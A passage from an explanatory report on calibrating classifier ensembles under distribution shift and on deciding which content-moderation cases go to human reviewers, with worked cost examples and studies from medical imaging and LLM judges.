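The third row shows the remedy from Wen and colleagues, who apply mixup only to the classes on which the network is overconfident. They identify these classes after each pass through the training data by comparing accuracy with confidence on held-out images. In one ensemble, cats and dogs received mixup in more than 80% of the passes, and cars and ships in less than 10%. The method kept the benefit of mixup on corrupted images and removed much of the harm on clean ones. Adding temperature scaling reduced the ECE further on clean images but not on corrupted ones.

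AugMix, in the last row, distorts the training images without changing their labels. It did best on corrupted images in both collections, perhaps partly because training on distorted images makes corrupted ones more familiar. A platform has no equivalent way to prepare a classifier for slang that does not exist yet.

### The case for recalibrating after averaging

An average of calibrated members is underconfident, so one natural remedy is to average first and recalibrate the result. Rahaman and Thiery (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, recommend this. One of their experiments used all 50,000 training images of CIFAR-100, without mixup:

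| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single networks | 70.8% | 9.8% | 0.411 |
| Average of these networks | 78.4% | 5.9% | 0.308 |
| Single networks, each with its own temperature | 70.8% | 2.1% | 0.396 |
| Average of the temperature-scaled networks | 78.4% | 13.2% | 0.331 |
| Average, then one temperature | 78.4% | 3.4% | 0.303 |

(These Brier scores add the squared errors over all 100 classes, so they are not comparable with those for yes-or-no filters.)

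Calibrating the members before averaging them gave the ensemble the worst ECE of all, because the raw networks' overconfidence had been offsetting the drop in confidence that averaging causes. The ensemble still had a better Brier score than the calibrated single networks because it was more accurate.

Most of their other experiments used very little data and heavy mixup. For CIFAR-10, they trained 30 networks on about 1,000 images and fitted temperatures on only 50 images, repeating the fit with 50 different samples. Again, calibrating the members first did worse on most measures than fitting a temperature for the whole ensemble. The best temperature for the ensemble was always below 1, which made the average prediction more confident.

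These results are mostly for clean images. In a test on CIFAR-10 images with added noise, single networks had an ECE of 6.6%, their plain average had 15.1%, and the average with a temperature fitted on clean images had 1.7%. So recalibrating after averaging can work on shifted data. But the temperature helped here by raising the ensemble's confidence, which was the right correction only because mixup had made the ensemble so underconfident that it remained so on noisy images. The test didn't include an ensemble whose members were calibrated before averaging, so it doesn't show which order is better under shift.

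### The case for calibrating members first

Averaging can go wrong when one member is much more overconfident than another. Suppose one filter gives a harmful post 0.01 and another gives it 0.80. The average is 0.41, so a platform with a threshold of 0.50 leaves the post up. If the first filter is overconfident and correcting it takes a temperature of 4, its corrected score is 0.24, which raises the average to 0.52, and the platform flags the post. A single temperature applied to the average cannot fix this, because it never moves a score across 0.50.

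Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift*, studied ensembles of two deliberately different members. One was a standard model and the other a "robust" model, trained or adapted so that it relied less on patterns specific to the training data. They gave each model a temperature that made its average confidence match its accuracy on clean data, then averaged the two. On 11 datasets with natural shifts, such as satellite images from new regions or photographs in place of sketches, the average accuracies were:

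| Model | Clean data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 88.7% | 65.2% |
| Robust | 86.8% | 72.3% |
| Both, calibrated and averaged | 90.3% | 74.5% |

With three artificial shifts included, calibrating the members before averaging raised the ensemble's accuracy from 73.1% to 74.7% on shifted data, and from 89.4% to 90.0% on clean data. Choosing the members' weights to maximise accuracy on clean data gave only 72.1% on shifted data, because this method tends to give more weight to the standard model.

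In one of the artificial shifts, comments that mentioned a Christian identity were mostly harmless in the training data but mostly toxic in the shifted data. The standard model was right on only 56.8% of the comments in its worst group, compared with 84.2% for the robust model. The ensemble fell between them because the cues the standard model relied on now favored the wrong label. Calibration on clean data did not prevent this, and the standard model's ECE on the shifted comments was 23.3%.

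In these experiments, Kumar and colleagues addressed a different question from Rahaman and Thiery's. They wanted the ensemble to choose the right class, and the improvement they report is in accuracy. They note that earlier work found no benefit from calibrating members that differ mainly in their random starting points, as Rahaman and Thiery's networks did. The members of Kumar and colleagues' ensemble also remained overconfident under shift. Averaged over all 14 datasets, the ECE rose from 1.6% to 11.3% for the standard model and from 2.3% to 6.8% for the robust one.

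### Eight tasks with natural shifts

The most direct evidence on the order comes from Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* They trained 420 models on eight tasks and tested them on shifts of the kind that occur in practice:

| Task | Classes | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Breast density in mammograms | 4 | The scanner |
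| Disease in chest X-rays | 2 | The scanner, patients and base rate |
| Diabetic eye disease | 5 | The equipment, patients and base rates |
| Tissue slides | 2 | The hospital's staining procedure |
| Animals in camera-trap photographs | 182 | The location and base rates |
| Everyday objects | 345 | Photographs give way to drawings, paintings and clip art |
| Animals (Living17) | 17 | The subtypes, such as different species of bear |
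| Animals and objects (Entity30) | 30 | The subtypes within each class |

Roschewitz and colleagues used a pool of models, some started from random weights and others from foundation models, which are large networks already trained on broad collections of data. They drew random groups of three models from this pool, averaged their probabilities and compared several recalibration methods, all fitted without labels from the shifted data.

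On shifted data, the ensembles were better calibrated than their members with every method. Temperature scaling before averaging consistently gave a lower ECE on shifted data than scaling afterwards. On clean data, scaling afterwards gave the lower ECE for five of the eight tasks: mammograms, chest X-rays, eye disease, Living17 and Entity30. Considering both kinds of data, Roschewitz and colleagues recommend calibrating the members before averaging.

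Ensembles of models initialized with foundation model weights were much better calibrated than ensembles of models trained from scratch, on both clean and shifted data. A developer who can choose the ensemble's members may gain more from choosing better ones than from changing the order of recalibration.

Training with label smoothing and a second penalty on confidence had a similar effect to mixup in Wen and colleagues' experiments. Without recalibration, this training made ensembles much better calibrated on shifted data in all eight tasks, but often worse calibrated on clean data.

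Roschewitz and colleagues also tried adding unrelated images of textures to the calibration data, about one for every ten ordinary images, and labelled each as equally likely to belong to every class. Confident predictions on these images increase the log-loss, so including them raises the fitted temperature. This improved single models' calibration on shifted data in every task, but often worsened it on clean data.

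For ensembles, the same method often increased the error on shifted mammograms, eye images and tissue slides, and did even more harm on clean data, whether the scaling came before or after averaging. Averaging had probably already lowered the ensembles' confidence enough, and the textures lowered it too far.

The results for single models are firmer than those for ensembles. The significance tests cover single models trained from scratch and show a clear difference between recalibration with and without the unrelated images. They do not compare scaling before averaging with scaling after it.

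### Why the order might matter

One explanation fits most of these results, but it is an inference that none of the studies tested directly. On clean data, averaging calibrated members makes the ensemble underconfident, and a temperature fitted after averaging corrects this. When the data change, the members become overconfident. The underconfidence from averaging would offset part of this error if the temperature had not already removed it.

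Suppose a platform averages the scores of three filters that are calibrated on old posts. Of the old posts with an average score of 0.80, 90% are harmful, so the platform fits a temperature of 0.63, which raises 0.80 to 0.90. Then the data change and the filters become overconfident. Of the new posts with an average score of 0.80, only 78% are harmful.

| Posts | Share harmful | Members calibrated, then averaged | Average scaled afterwards |
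|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| New | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

The scaled average is exactly right for the old posts but 0.12 too high for the new ones. The unscaled average is 0.10 too low for the old posts and almost right for the new ones.

The better choice depends on the share of these posts that are new. If wrongly removing a post carries a loss of 17 and missing a harmful one carries a loss of 3, the threshold is 17/20 = 0.85. With the scaled average, the platform flags all these posts, adding an expected loss of 1.40 for each new post. With the unscaled average, it leaves them all up, adding 1.00 for each old post. Scaling afterwards therefore gives a lower expected loss as long as new posts make up less than about 42% of the posts with this average.

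The mental-health text classifier described earlier supports this explanation. After averaging, it needed a temperature below 1 on familiar data but above 1 on an external corpus, so applying the familiar-data temperature to the external corpus would have moved the scores in the wrong direction. Kumar and colleagues' experiment with weights found a similar pattern for accuracy, as optimising the ensemble on clean data reduced its robustness.

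The ensemble's caution probably comes partly from disagreement among its members. If three filters give a post in new slang 0.95, 0.95 and 0.35, the average is 0.75, but the temperature of 0.63 raises it back to 0.85. Abe and colleagues' results suggest that disagreement offers limited protection, because members that are all confident also tend to agree. If all three filters wrongly give the post 0.95, the average is also 0.95, so averaging adds no caution to preserve.

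Another possible explanation is that Roschewitz and colleagues' ensembles could combine different network designs, which may have needed different temperatures. Scaling the members before averaging can correct each one separately, as in Kumar and colleagues' experiments, but a single temperature applied after averaging cannot. An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations by giving each member its own temperature, then comparing the ensemble with and without a further temperature on the average.

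The order of the steps may matter less than whether the temperature is chosen to calibrate the members or the ensemble. Rahaman and Thiery also applied one shared temperature to all the members before averaging, choosing the temperature that made the average fit the calibration data best. This performed about as well as scaling after averaging, and *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* confirms the result. Both methods calibrate the ensemble on clean data, so if the first explanation is right, both should lose the same protection under shift.

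That paper argues more broadly for tuning an ensemble as a whole. In tests on images, graphs, tables and text, joint tuning generally matched or improved on tuning each member separately, and it helped most clearly with setting the temperature and deciding when to stop training. Joint tuning needs labelled cases that no member was trained on. Giving each member its own held-out cases makes the members more diverse but leaves no common set for checking the ensemble, so the paper proposes partly overlapping held-out sets as a compromise.

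Ensembles that combine votes probably face the same choice. Recalibrating the vote share on old posts is like scaling after averaging. If seven yes votes out of ten meant a probability of 0.85 on the old posts, the platform will keep reading seven votes as 0.85 after a shift, even if the votes are now split because the members are less reliable on the new posts. This too is an inference, because the image studies averaged probabilities rather than combining votes.

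### Satellite images under cloud

Averaging lowers an ensemble's confidence by a limited amount, which may not be enough under a severe shift. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers for a simpler classifier to use. Eight of them were trained on satellite or aerial images. The researchers kept the encoders fixed, trained small classifiers on their outputs, and added simulated cloud and other corruptions to the test images.

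On two collections of ordinary colour images, the satellite encoders and the general-purpose ones had almost the same ECE on clean images, 0.023 and 0.024. Under heavy cloud, their ECE rose to 0.44 and 0.25 respectively. The satellite encoders lost just as much of the information needed for the task as the general-purpose ones, even though their outputs changed less under corruption, and the classifiers' confidence stayed high.

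Neither temperature scaling nor ensembles could counteract the loss of calibration. At the heaviest level of cloud, mean accuracy fell to 15%, so a calibrated classifier would have had an average confidence of only 0.15. By comparison, averaging calibrated networks in Rahaman and Thiery's CIFAR-100 experiment produced an ECE of 13%, which roughly indicates how much averaging can lower confidence. The fixed encoders also limit the ensembles, because classifiers that share an encoder all receive the same damaged information.

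A third method, a Gaussian process, is a statistical model whose predictions can become less certain as inputs move away from its training data. It did roughly halve the ECE under severe cloud, but it tripled the ECE on clean images. It could therefore be a poor choice for a classifier that rarely receives images with severe cloud.

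## Which cases should go to human reviewers?

The formula for the cost-optimal threshold assumes that a platform must either flag or clear every post automatically. If the platform can also send posts to a person, review is worthwhile when it costs less than the mistakes it prevents. The probabilities for which this is true form the review band.

### Chow's rule

Let a false positive cost F = 10, a false negative M = 50 and a review R = 1, and assume for now that reviewers are always right. For a post that is harmful with probability p, clearing costs pM on average, flagging costs (1 − p)F, and a review always costs R. Clearing beats review when pM < R, and flagging beats review when (1 − p)F < R. The platform should therefore

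- clear the post if p is below R/M = 0.02,
- flag it if p is above 1 − R/F = 0.90,
- send it to a reviewer otherwise.

This is Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow, who worked on automatic character recognition in the 1950s.

| Probability of harm | Cost of clearing | Cost of flagging | Cost of review | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 9.9 | 1 | Clear |
| 0.10 | 5 | 9 | 1 | Review |
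| 0.60 | 30 | 4 | 1 | Review |
| 0.95 | 47.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Flag |

Without reviewers, the best threshold would be 10/60, or about 0.17. The band extends much further above this threshold than below it because missing a harmful post is five times as bad as flagging a harmless one. As reviews become more expensive, the band narrows from both sides. It disappears when R reaches FM/(F + M) = 8.33, the expected loss of either automatic decision at the threshold.

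### Reviewers who make mistakes

Suppose reviewers miss a fraction m of harmful posts and wrongly flag a fraction f of harmless ones. A review then costs R + pmM + (1 − p)fF on average. Setting this equal to the cost of clearing and to the cost of flagging gives the new cut-offs:

lower cut-off = (R + fF) / ((1 − m)M + fF)

upper cut-off = ((1 − f)F − R) / ((1 − f)F + mM)

With m = 0.10 and f = 0.05, the band shrinks from 0.02–0.90 to 0.033–0.59. The upper end moves most because most posts there are harmful and missing one costs a lot. For a post at 0.80, the average cost is 2 for flagging and 5.1 for review, of which 4 comes from the chance that the reviewer clears a harmful post.

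Expert reviewers can miss more than 10% of positive cases. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* that standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without AI, found 73.8% of breast cancers and correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. The remaining cancers were diagnosed before the next screening round or within two years. With these error rates and the platform's costs, the band would run from 0.031 to 0.39.

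Even those figures may be too favourable, because they average over easy and hard cases, while a review band selects hard ones. *Trust or Escalate* (2025) gives some evidence of this in a study of language models that judge chatbots' answers. Of the people asked, 90.2% gave the majority's verdict on pairs of answers that the models judged, compared with 81.5% on pairs that the models declined to judge. A platform should therefore measure its reviewers' error rates on posts in the band.

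### A fixed number of reviews

Many platforms have a set number of reviewers, so the question is which posts they should see. Each review by an accurate reviewer avoids the loss of the better automatic decision, which is the smaller of pM and (1 − p)F. Suppose a day's 10,000 posts look like this:

| Probability of harm | Posts | Loss avoided per review |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9,000 | 0.5 |
| 0.05 | 500 | 2.5 |
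| 0.15 | 200 | 7.5 |
| 0.40 | 150 | 6 |
| 0.70 | 100 | 3 |
| 0.95 | 50 | 0.5 |

Chow's rule sends the 950 posts scored from 0.05 to 0.70 to review. If reviewers have time for only 350, the platform should choose those scored 0.15 and 0.40. Raising R in the formulas until the band holds 350 posts gives the same result. At R = 4, the band runs from 0.08 to 0.60.

With 250 reviews, checking the 200 posts at 0.15 and 50 of those at 0.40 avoids a total loss of 1,800. Picking the posts closest to 0.50 would mean checking those at 0.40 and 0.70, which avoids only 1,200.

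Sending a fixed number of posts to reviewers keeps their workload steady when the data change, but the risk in the posts decided automatically can rise. Using fixed cut-offs on a calibrated probability keeps that risk steady, but the reviewers' workload can rise.

### What miscalibration does to the band

Suppose the filter is overconfident, and only 70% of the posts it scores 0.95 are harmful. The platform flags them automatically, at an average cost of 0.30 × 10 = 3 each, although a review would cost 1. These posts never enter the review band, so the reviewers cannot discover the problem. To find it, the platform needs labels from outside the band, for instance from posts picked at random.

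The same can happen with low scores. If 5% of posts scored 0.01 are harmful, clearing one costs 2.5 on average. An underconfident filter instead sends reviewers posts they don't need to see. If 97% of posts scored 0.85 are harmful, reviewing one costs 1, while flagging it without review would cost 0.3 on average. With accurate reviewers, an unnecessary review wastes at most the cost of the review, so underconfidence is usually the less harmful error.

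An average of calibrated members tends to be underconfident on familiar data, so it usually sends too many posts to review rather than too few, which is the less serious error. If fewer than 2% of all posts are harmful, however, the base rate is below the lower cut-off. Averaging then pulls probabilities towards that base rate, and some posts that need review may fall below the cut-off and not get it.

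### Uncertain averages and disagreeing members

An ensemble offers another possible reason for referral, which is that its members disagree. A common measure of disagreement is mutual information. It uses the entropy H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is zero for a certain prediction and highest at 0.50. For K members with mean probability p̄,

mutual information = H(p̄) − (1/K) Σ H(pᵢ)

This is the earlier identity for an ensemble's uncertainty, with entropy in place of squared probabilities. If all members give the same probability, the result is zero, however uncertain they are. Two posts show how the signals can conflict:

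| Post | Five members' probabilities | Mean | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| B | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.12 |

Chow's rule sends post A to a reviewer and flags post B. A rule based on disagreement might instead send B to a reviewer and let the machine decide A.

Post A might be a violent remark that could be a joke or a threat. All the members have learned that such remarks are harmful half the time, so training more members would not help. A reviewer needs more information to settle the case, such as the conversation around the post. The members disagree about post B, perhaps because they were trained on too few similar posts, and a person may find the case easy.

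Whether disagreement among the members should count depends on the costs. Suppose that 92% of posts with a mean of 0.92 are harmful, but that this figure is 96% when the members agree and 80% when they disagree, which happens for a quarter of these posts. Flagging then costs an average of 0.4 per post when they agree and 2 when they disagree, so the platform should review only the posts on which they disagree. If 92% were harmful in both groups, disagreement would be no reason to send a post to an accurate reviewer. The platform can check whether the groups differ by recalibrating the mean on labelled posts, separately for low and high disagreement.

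With the cut-offs at 0.02 and 0.90, the two signals have little room to conflict. If five members average more than 0.90, none can score below 0.50, and if they average less than 0.02, none can score as high as 0.10. Any larger disagreement puts the mean between the cut-offs. Neither signal helps with a threat in new slang that every member scores 0.01.

### A test on thyroid ultrasound images

Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, built an ensemble that uses ultrasound images of lumps in the thyroid gland. For each image, it suggests a biopsy, suggests no biopsy, or refers the image to a radiologist, mainly based on disagreement within the ensemble.

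The researchers used 5,000 images, 71.5% of them malignant, and ran the experiment five times, each time holding out a different 1,000 images for testing. In each run, they trained five copies of the same network on 3,000 images, starting from different random seeds. They used another 400 images to decide when to stop training, 200 for calibration, and 400 to choose cut-offs. They recalibrated each network separately, with a multiplier and an offset for each class's logit, and then averaged the networks' probabilities.

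An image went to a radiologist if its mutual information was above a cut-off that 80% of images were meant to pass. For the others, a low mean probability led to no biopsy, a high one to a biopsy, and one in between to a radiologist. Sadib and colleagues did not derive these cut-offs from costs. They chose them so that, on the 400 images, at least 98% of the lumps spared a biopsy were benign and at least 95% of those sent for one were malignant. The results on the test images were:

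| | No biopsy | Biopsy | Radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant (3,574) | 14 | 2,852 | 708 |
| Benign (1,426) | 429 | 148 | 849 |

The radiologists would receive 31% of the images. Only 0.4% of the malignant lumps were in the "no biopsy" group, but they made up 3.2% of that small group, more than the intended 2%. Nobody recorded what radiologists would have decided, so it is unknown how many of the 708 malignant lumps they would have recognised.

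The cut-offs varied widely across the five repetitions. The lower one ranged from 0.01 to 0.38 and the upper one from 0.55 to 0.92, and the share of cases referred to reviewers ranged from 23% to 39%. Four hundred labelled images were evidently too few to set the cut-offs reliably.

Sadib and colleagues also compared mutual information with a simpler signal, the closeness of the mean probability to 0.50. They ranked the images by each signal and measured the error rate among the images kept, averaged over every possible number of referrals. The average error rate was 4.5% with mutual information and 3.1% with the mean. When the mean replaced mutual information in the full procedure, the share of malignant lumps not sent for biopsy fell from 0.39% to 0.14%, with about the same number of referrals. Those two shares represent only a few images, but the difference in ranking was clear. This result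 fits the finding by Abe and colleagues that disagreement adds little information beyond the members' own scores, at least when the members differ only in their random seeds.

Sadib and colleagues then applied a frozen ensemble to 614 images from another collection, in which 38% of the lumps were malignant and the images were cropped by a different method. The ECE rose from 0.014 to 0.190, and the AUC fell from 0.94 to 0.79. For this test, their main policy used a stricter disagreement cut-off, set so that half of the original images would pass. Only 21% of the new images passed, and the ensemble referred 84% of the new images to a radiologist. It recommended against a biopsy for six lumps, all of them benign. It recommended a biopsy for 94 lumps, of which 22 (23%) were benign, although the policy was meant to keep that share to at most 5%.

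With the original cut-offs, the share referred was lower, at 63%, and 83 of 221 recommended biopsies (38%) were for benign lumps. The new base rate explains only part of this high benign share. If the ensemble had treated each class as before, the drop from 71.5% to 38% malignant would have raised it from 5% to about 17%. The members disagreed more on the unfamiliar images, so many more images went to a radiologist, but the members' predictions were also much less reliable than before on the images where they still agreed.

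### Mammography screening in Sweden

Routing by score can work well even if the score is not a probability. Gommers and colleagues report a trial in which about 106,000 women had either standard screening or screening supported by an AI system. The system scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

With AI, screening found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were slightly rarer with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76. This difference could be due to chance, but it was enough to show that AI-supported screening met the trial's standard of being no more than 20% worse. In an earlier analysis of the first 80,000 women, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus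 standard double reading*, found that the AI group needed 44% fewer readings. Their figures by score show why:

| Score | Examinations | Cancers found | Share with cancer | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 30,464 | 6 | 0.02% | One |
| 8 or 9 | 6,351 | 30 | 0.5% | One |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 7.2% | Two |

The score ranks examinations very well, but only 7% of examinations that scored 10 out of 10 had cancer. The developers had "calibrated" the scale only in the sense that about a tenth of examinations should receive each score. Even this did not hold exactly in the trial, where 2,875 examinations received a 10 instead of about 4,000. Lång and colleagues used the local population's scores to set the cut-off for the highest-risk 1%, which were specially marked for radiologists. This fixes the workload without requiring probabilities.

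The trial therefore does not show whether calibrated probabilities would have routed examinations better. It also did not test the effect of routing alone, since radiologists in the AI group saw the scores and, for examinations scored 8 or higher, marks on suspicious areas. This information may have helped them find some of the additional cancers. A radiologist read every examination, so the trial did not test fully automatic decisions.

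Real costs suggest that this last choice was sensible. In *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness*, Lyth, Gialias and colleagues (2025) estimate that one reading costs €2.7 and recalling a woman for further tests costs €371. By Chow's rule, recalling a woman without a reading would make sense only if the probability of cancer were above 1 − 2.7/371, or 99.3%. It was 28% among the specially marked examinations. Among examinations with scores of 1 to 7, radiologists read about 5,000 for each cancer they found, at a cost of roughly €13,700. Clearing these examinations unread would be cheaper only if finding a cancer at screening were worth less than that.

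Software updates can change what a cut-off achieves. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared the version used in the trial with a newer one on the same 117,709 Norwegian examinations. The older version gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer one to 93.5%. The number of examinations with a score of 10 hardly changed, and neither did the share of them with cancer (5.4% and 5.5%). But the number of screen-detected cancers with lower scores fell from 95 to 48, so the risk in the group that would get a single reading roughly halved. Another update could raise that risk without any visible change in the workload.

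### Guarantees for escalation and abstention

Chow's rule needs calibrated probabilities. *Trust or Escalate* describes a method that limits the error rate of automatic decisions even if the scores are miscalibrated. The task is to choose the better of two texts, and a choice counts as an error if it differs from the human majority. A cheap language model judges first. If its confidence is below a cut-off, the pair goes to a stronger model, and if the strongest model is not confident enough either, the system abstains. A platform could then send the pair to a person.

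For a single judge, the procedure for setting the cut-off is:

1. Start with a very strict cut-off and count the errors among the calibration cases that pass it.
2. From this count, use the binomial distribution to calculate an upper limit for the true error rate that holds with a chosen probability, such as 90%.
3. Lower the cut-off step by step, and stop before the upper limit exceeds the target.

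Suppose the target is an error rate of at most 10% and 200 calibration cases pass a cut-off. With 12 errors, the observed rate is 6% and the upper limit is about 9%, so the cut-off is acceptable. With 16 errors, the observed rate of 8% is still below the target, but the upper limit is about 11%, so the cut-off fails.

In 1,000 runs on summaries of online posts, each using 500 calibration cases, the full chain of models with this safety margin reached 90% agreement with people 90.8% of the time, while judging 55.7% of the pairs. The strongest model alone reached that target in only 42.0% of runs when its verdicts were accepted at a stated confidence of at least 0.90, and in 47.5% when the cut-off was chosen from the observed error rate without a margin. The guarantee holds even if confidence is miscalibrated, but the system has to abstain more often when confidence is a poor guide to which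 verdicts are right.

The guarantee applies to the average of all accepted decisions, whereas Chow's rule is applied to each case. MAPIE's *Risk Control for LLM as a Judge with Abstention*, a worked example from a software library for such methods, shows the difference. It simulates a judge that estimates the probability that each answer contains invented claims, and looks for a lower and an upper cut-off between which the judge abstains. The targets are that at least 85% of the answers accepted as sound are sound, and that at least 80% of those rejected are not.

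The resulting cut-offs are 0.40 and 0.50. On test data, the two rates were 92.9% and 87.3%, and the judge abstained on 8.1% of answers. Under the formulas used to simulate the scores, an answer scored exactly 0.50 is equally likely to be sound or unsound. The judge still rejects it, because the many clear cases keep the average high. If a wrong rejection is ten times as bad as a review, a person should review that answer.

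Both methods assume that the calibration cases and the new cases are random draws from the same population. Suppose the verdicts a judge is confident enough to give are right for 95% of familiar posts and 70% of posts in new slang. If slang makes up 10% of these verdicts in the calibration data, the overall rate is 92.5%, which meets a 90% target. If slang later makes up half, the rate falls to 82.5% and the guarantee no longer holds, even though the judge's accuracy on each type hasn't changed.

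*Trust or Escalate* includes one test under shift, in which the calibration and test cases contained answers from different chatbots. The method still met its targets in more than 90% of runs, though at a target of 85% agreement it judged 55.4% of the pairs, down from 63.2%. This is encouraging, but the shift was mild because the platform and the task stayed the same. In the thyroid study, whose cut-offs had no such guarantee, error targets failed badly under a larger shift.

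### Combining a reviewer's answer with the model's probability

After a review, platforms usually replace the model's output with the reviewer's answer. This throws away information if both make mistakes. Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers, in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, use Bayes' rule to combine them. For a yes-or-no decision, their formula becomes

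new odds = model's odds × P(answer | harmful) / P(answer | harmless)

Suppose the reviewer misses 10% of harmful posts and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If the model gives a post a 0.80 probability of being harmful and the reviewer calls it harmless, the new odds of harm are 4 × 0.10/0.95 = 0.42, a probability of 0.30. This is still above the threshold of 0.17, so the platform should flag the post. The average loss is 7.0 from flagging it and 14.8 from following the reviewer.

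If the platform has adjusted its review band to 0.033–0.59 to account for the reviewer's errors, the combined probability never overturns the answer from a single review. Combining is useful for posts outside that band that get reviewed, perhaps on appeal, and for deciding whether to ask for another review. If the model gives a post a probability of 0.30 and the reviewer calls it harmless, the combined probability is 0.043. This is above the lower cut-off of 0.033, so a second, independent review is worthwhile. Its expected total cost is 1.7, compared with 2.2 for clearing the post.

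Kerrigan and colleagues tested the method on images that people had labelled online. On small photographs in ten classes, the error rate was 4.6% for the people, 6.1% for one of the networks and 2.9% for the two combined. On distorted photographs in 16 classes, the rates were 10.0% for the people, 11.1% for the network and 6.6% for the two combined. Because the method started with reasonable assumptions about the reviewers and the networks, as few as ten labelled images were enough to fit it.

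The model's probabilities have to be calibrated before they are combined with human answers. When Kerrigan and colleagues made a network overconfident without changing which labels it chose, the human answers rarely changed the combined result, so the combined error rate moved towards that of the network alone. When they made the network underconfident, the combined error rate moved towards that of the people alone.

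The formula also assumes that, among posts with the same true label, the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the model's. Showing reviewers the score first can break this assumption. If a reviewer copied the model and called a post at 0.80 harmful, the formula would raise the probability to 0.99 without any new evidence. The radiologists in the Swedish trial saw the scores, so their answers could not be used in this formula as they were. The same problem arises if the reviewer and the model tend to misjudge the same posts for other reasons. When Kerrigan and colleagues replaced the person with a second model, the combination was often no better than the better of the two models. They suspect this is because models make similar mistakes.

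Logistic regression can learn from labelled cases how much weight to give each person's or model's judgments. Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024) used it this way in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*. They represented each judgment as a number whose sign shows the answer and whose size shows the confidence, then fitted a weight for each person or model. Their data included 503 judgments by neuroscientists, who had to tell real summaries of studies from versions with altered results. Three language models from 2023 were slightly better at this than the scientists, yet adding a scientist improved every combination of models. Yáñez and colleagues attribute the improvement to the fact that both people and models were more accurate when they were more confident, and that people and models found different cases difficult. They expect the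 benefit to shrink as the models' lead over people grows, because a model that made no errors would gain nothing from a reviewer.

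## How can a loss of calibration be detected?

Calibration is a measure of how well scores match outcomes, so a platform needs labelled posts to confirm that its filter is no longer calibrated. Labelling is slow and expensive, but some warning signs can be detected without it.

### Signals that need no labels

The platform can compare this week's posts with the calibration data, for example by language, length and vocabulary. It can also compare the two groups' scores, commonly with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. If 90% of the calibration posts scored below 0.20 but only 84% of this week's do, and the gap is no larger at any other score, the statistic is 0.06. With 10,000 posts in each group, chance alone rarely produces a gap above 0.02. If the platform uses an ensemble, it can also track the share of posts on which the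 members disagree.

All three can give false alarms. A flood of birthday greetings changes both the posts and the scores, but the filter may score every greeting correctly. They can also miss a real loss of calibration. If the platform changes its policy on insults, the same posts get the same scores, but some of those scores are now wrong. If a few threats use new slang and every member scores them 0.01, the distribution of scores barely changes and the members don't disagree.

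The average score is just as ambiguous. A calibrated filter's average score equals the base rate of harmful posts, so a rise from 0.05 to 0.08 could mean that harmful posts have become more common or that the filter has started to score harmless posts too high.

### Disagreement as an estimate of the error rate

Under one condition, the rate at which two classifiers disagree equals their error rate. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of image networks that differed only in their random starting points or in the order of the training images. The two networks disagreed on about as many new images as each got wrong. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, networks with different starting points had an average error rate of 33.7% and disagreed on 30.7% of images. When the networks also had separate training images, the figures were 33.6% and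 34.8%.

This is surprising because two networks with the same error rate could make identical mistakes and never disagree. Jiang and colleagues prove that disagreement and error are equal on average if the vote share is calibrated, taken over all the networks that the training procedure could produce. For a yes-or-no filter, consider all posts with a vote share of v:

1. Two randomly chosen members disagree if one says yes and the other no, which has probability 2v(1 − v).
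2. Because the vote share is calibrated, a fraction v of these posts are harmful. A random member misses each of them with probability 1 − v.
3. The other 1 − v are harmless, and a random member wrongly flags each of them with probability v.
4. The error rate is therefore v(1 − v) + (1 − v)v, which is also 2v(1 − v).

At a vote share of 0.90, the members' disagreement rate and error rate are both 0.18. If the data change so that only 70% of the posts with this vote share are harmful, the members still disagree 18% of the time, but their error rate rises to 0.70 × 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.34.

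Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that checking the condition requires labels, which defeats the purpose of the method. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, call the approach circular. They show that the expected disagreement is the error rate implied by the ensemble's vote shares, so it cannot be used to detect errors in those shares. They also tested 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10, using familiar images and a collection that adds images from another source. Calibration was worse on the second collection, and it worsened on both as disagreement increased.

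The equality sometimes holds after a shift. Jiang and colleagues trained networks on photographs, art, cartoons or sketches and tested each network on the other three types. For networks pretrained on a broad image collection, the equality held approximately in all but three combinations of training and test type. Two of the exceptions were networks trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches. A platform's operators cannot check whether the equality holds without labels. But in Kirsch and Gal's tests, the error rate still rose almost linearly with disagreement, so a rise in disagreement is a good reason to start labelling.

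### Auditing confident decisions

A platform that sends uncertain posts to people already has labels, but only from the review band. Those labels don't cover harmful posts that the filter confidently cleared or harmless ones that it confidently flagged. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) describes a similar gap in the common practice of auditing only flagged records, which overlooks records that should have been flagged but weren't.

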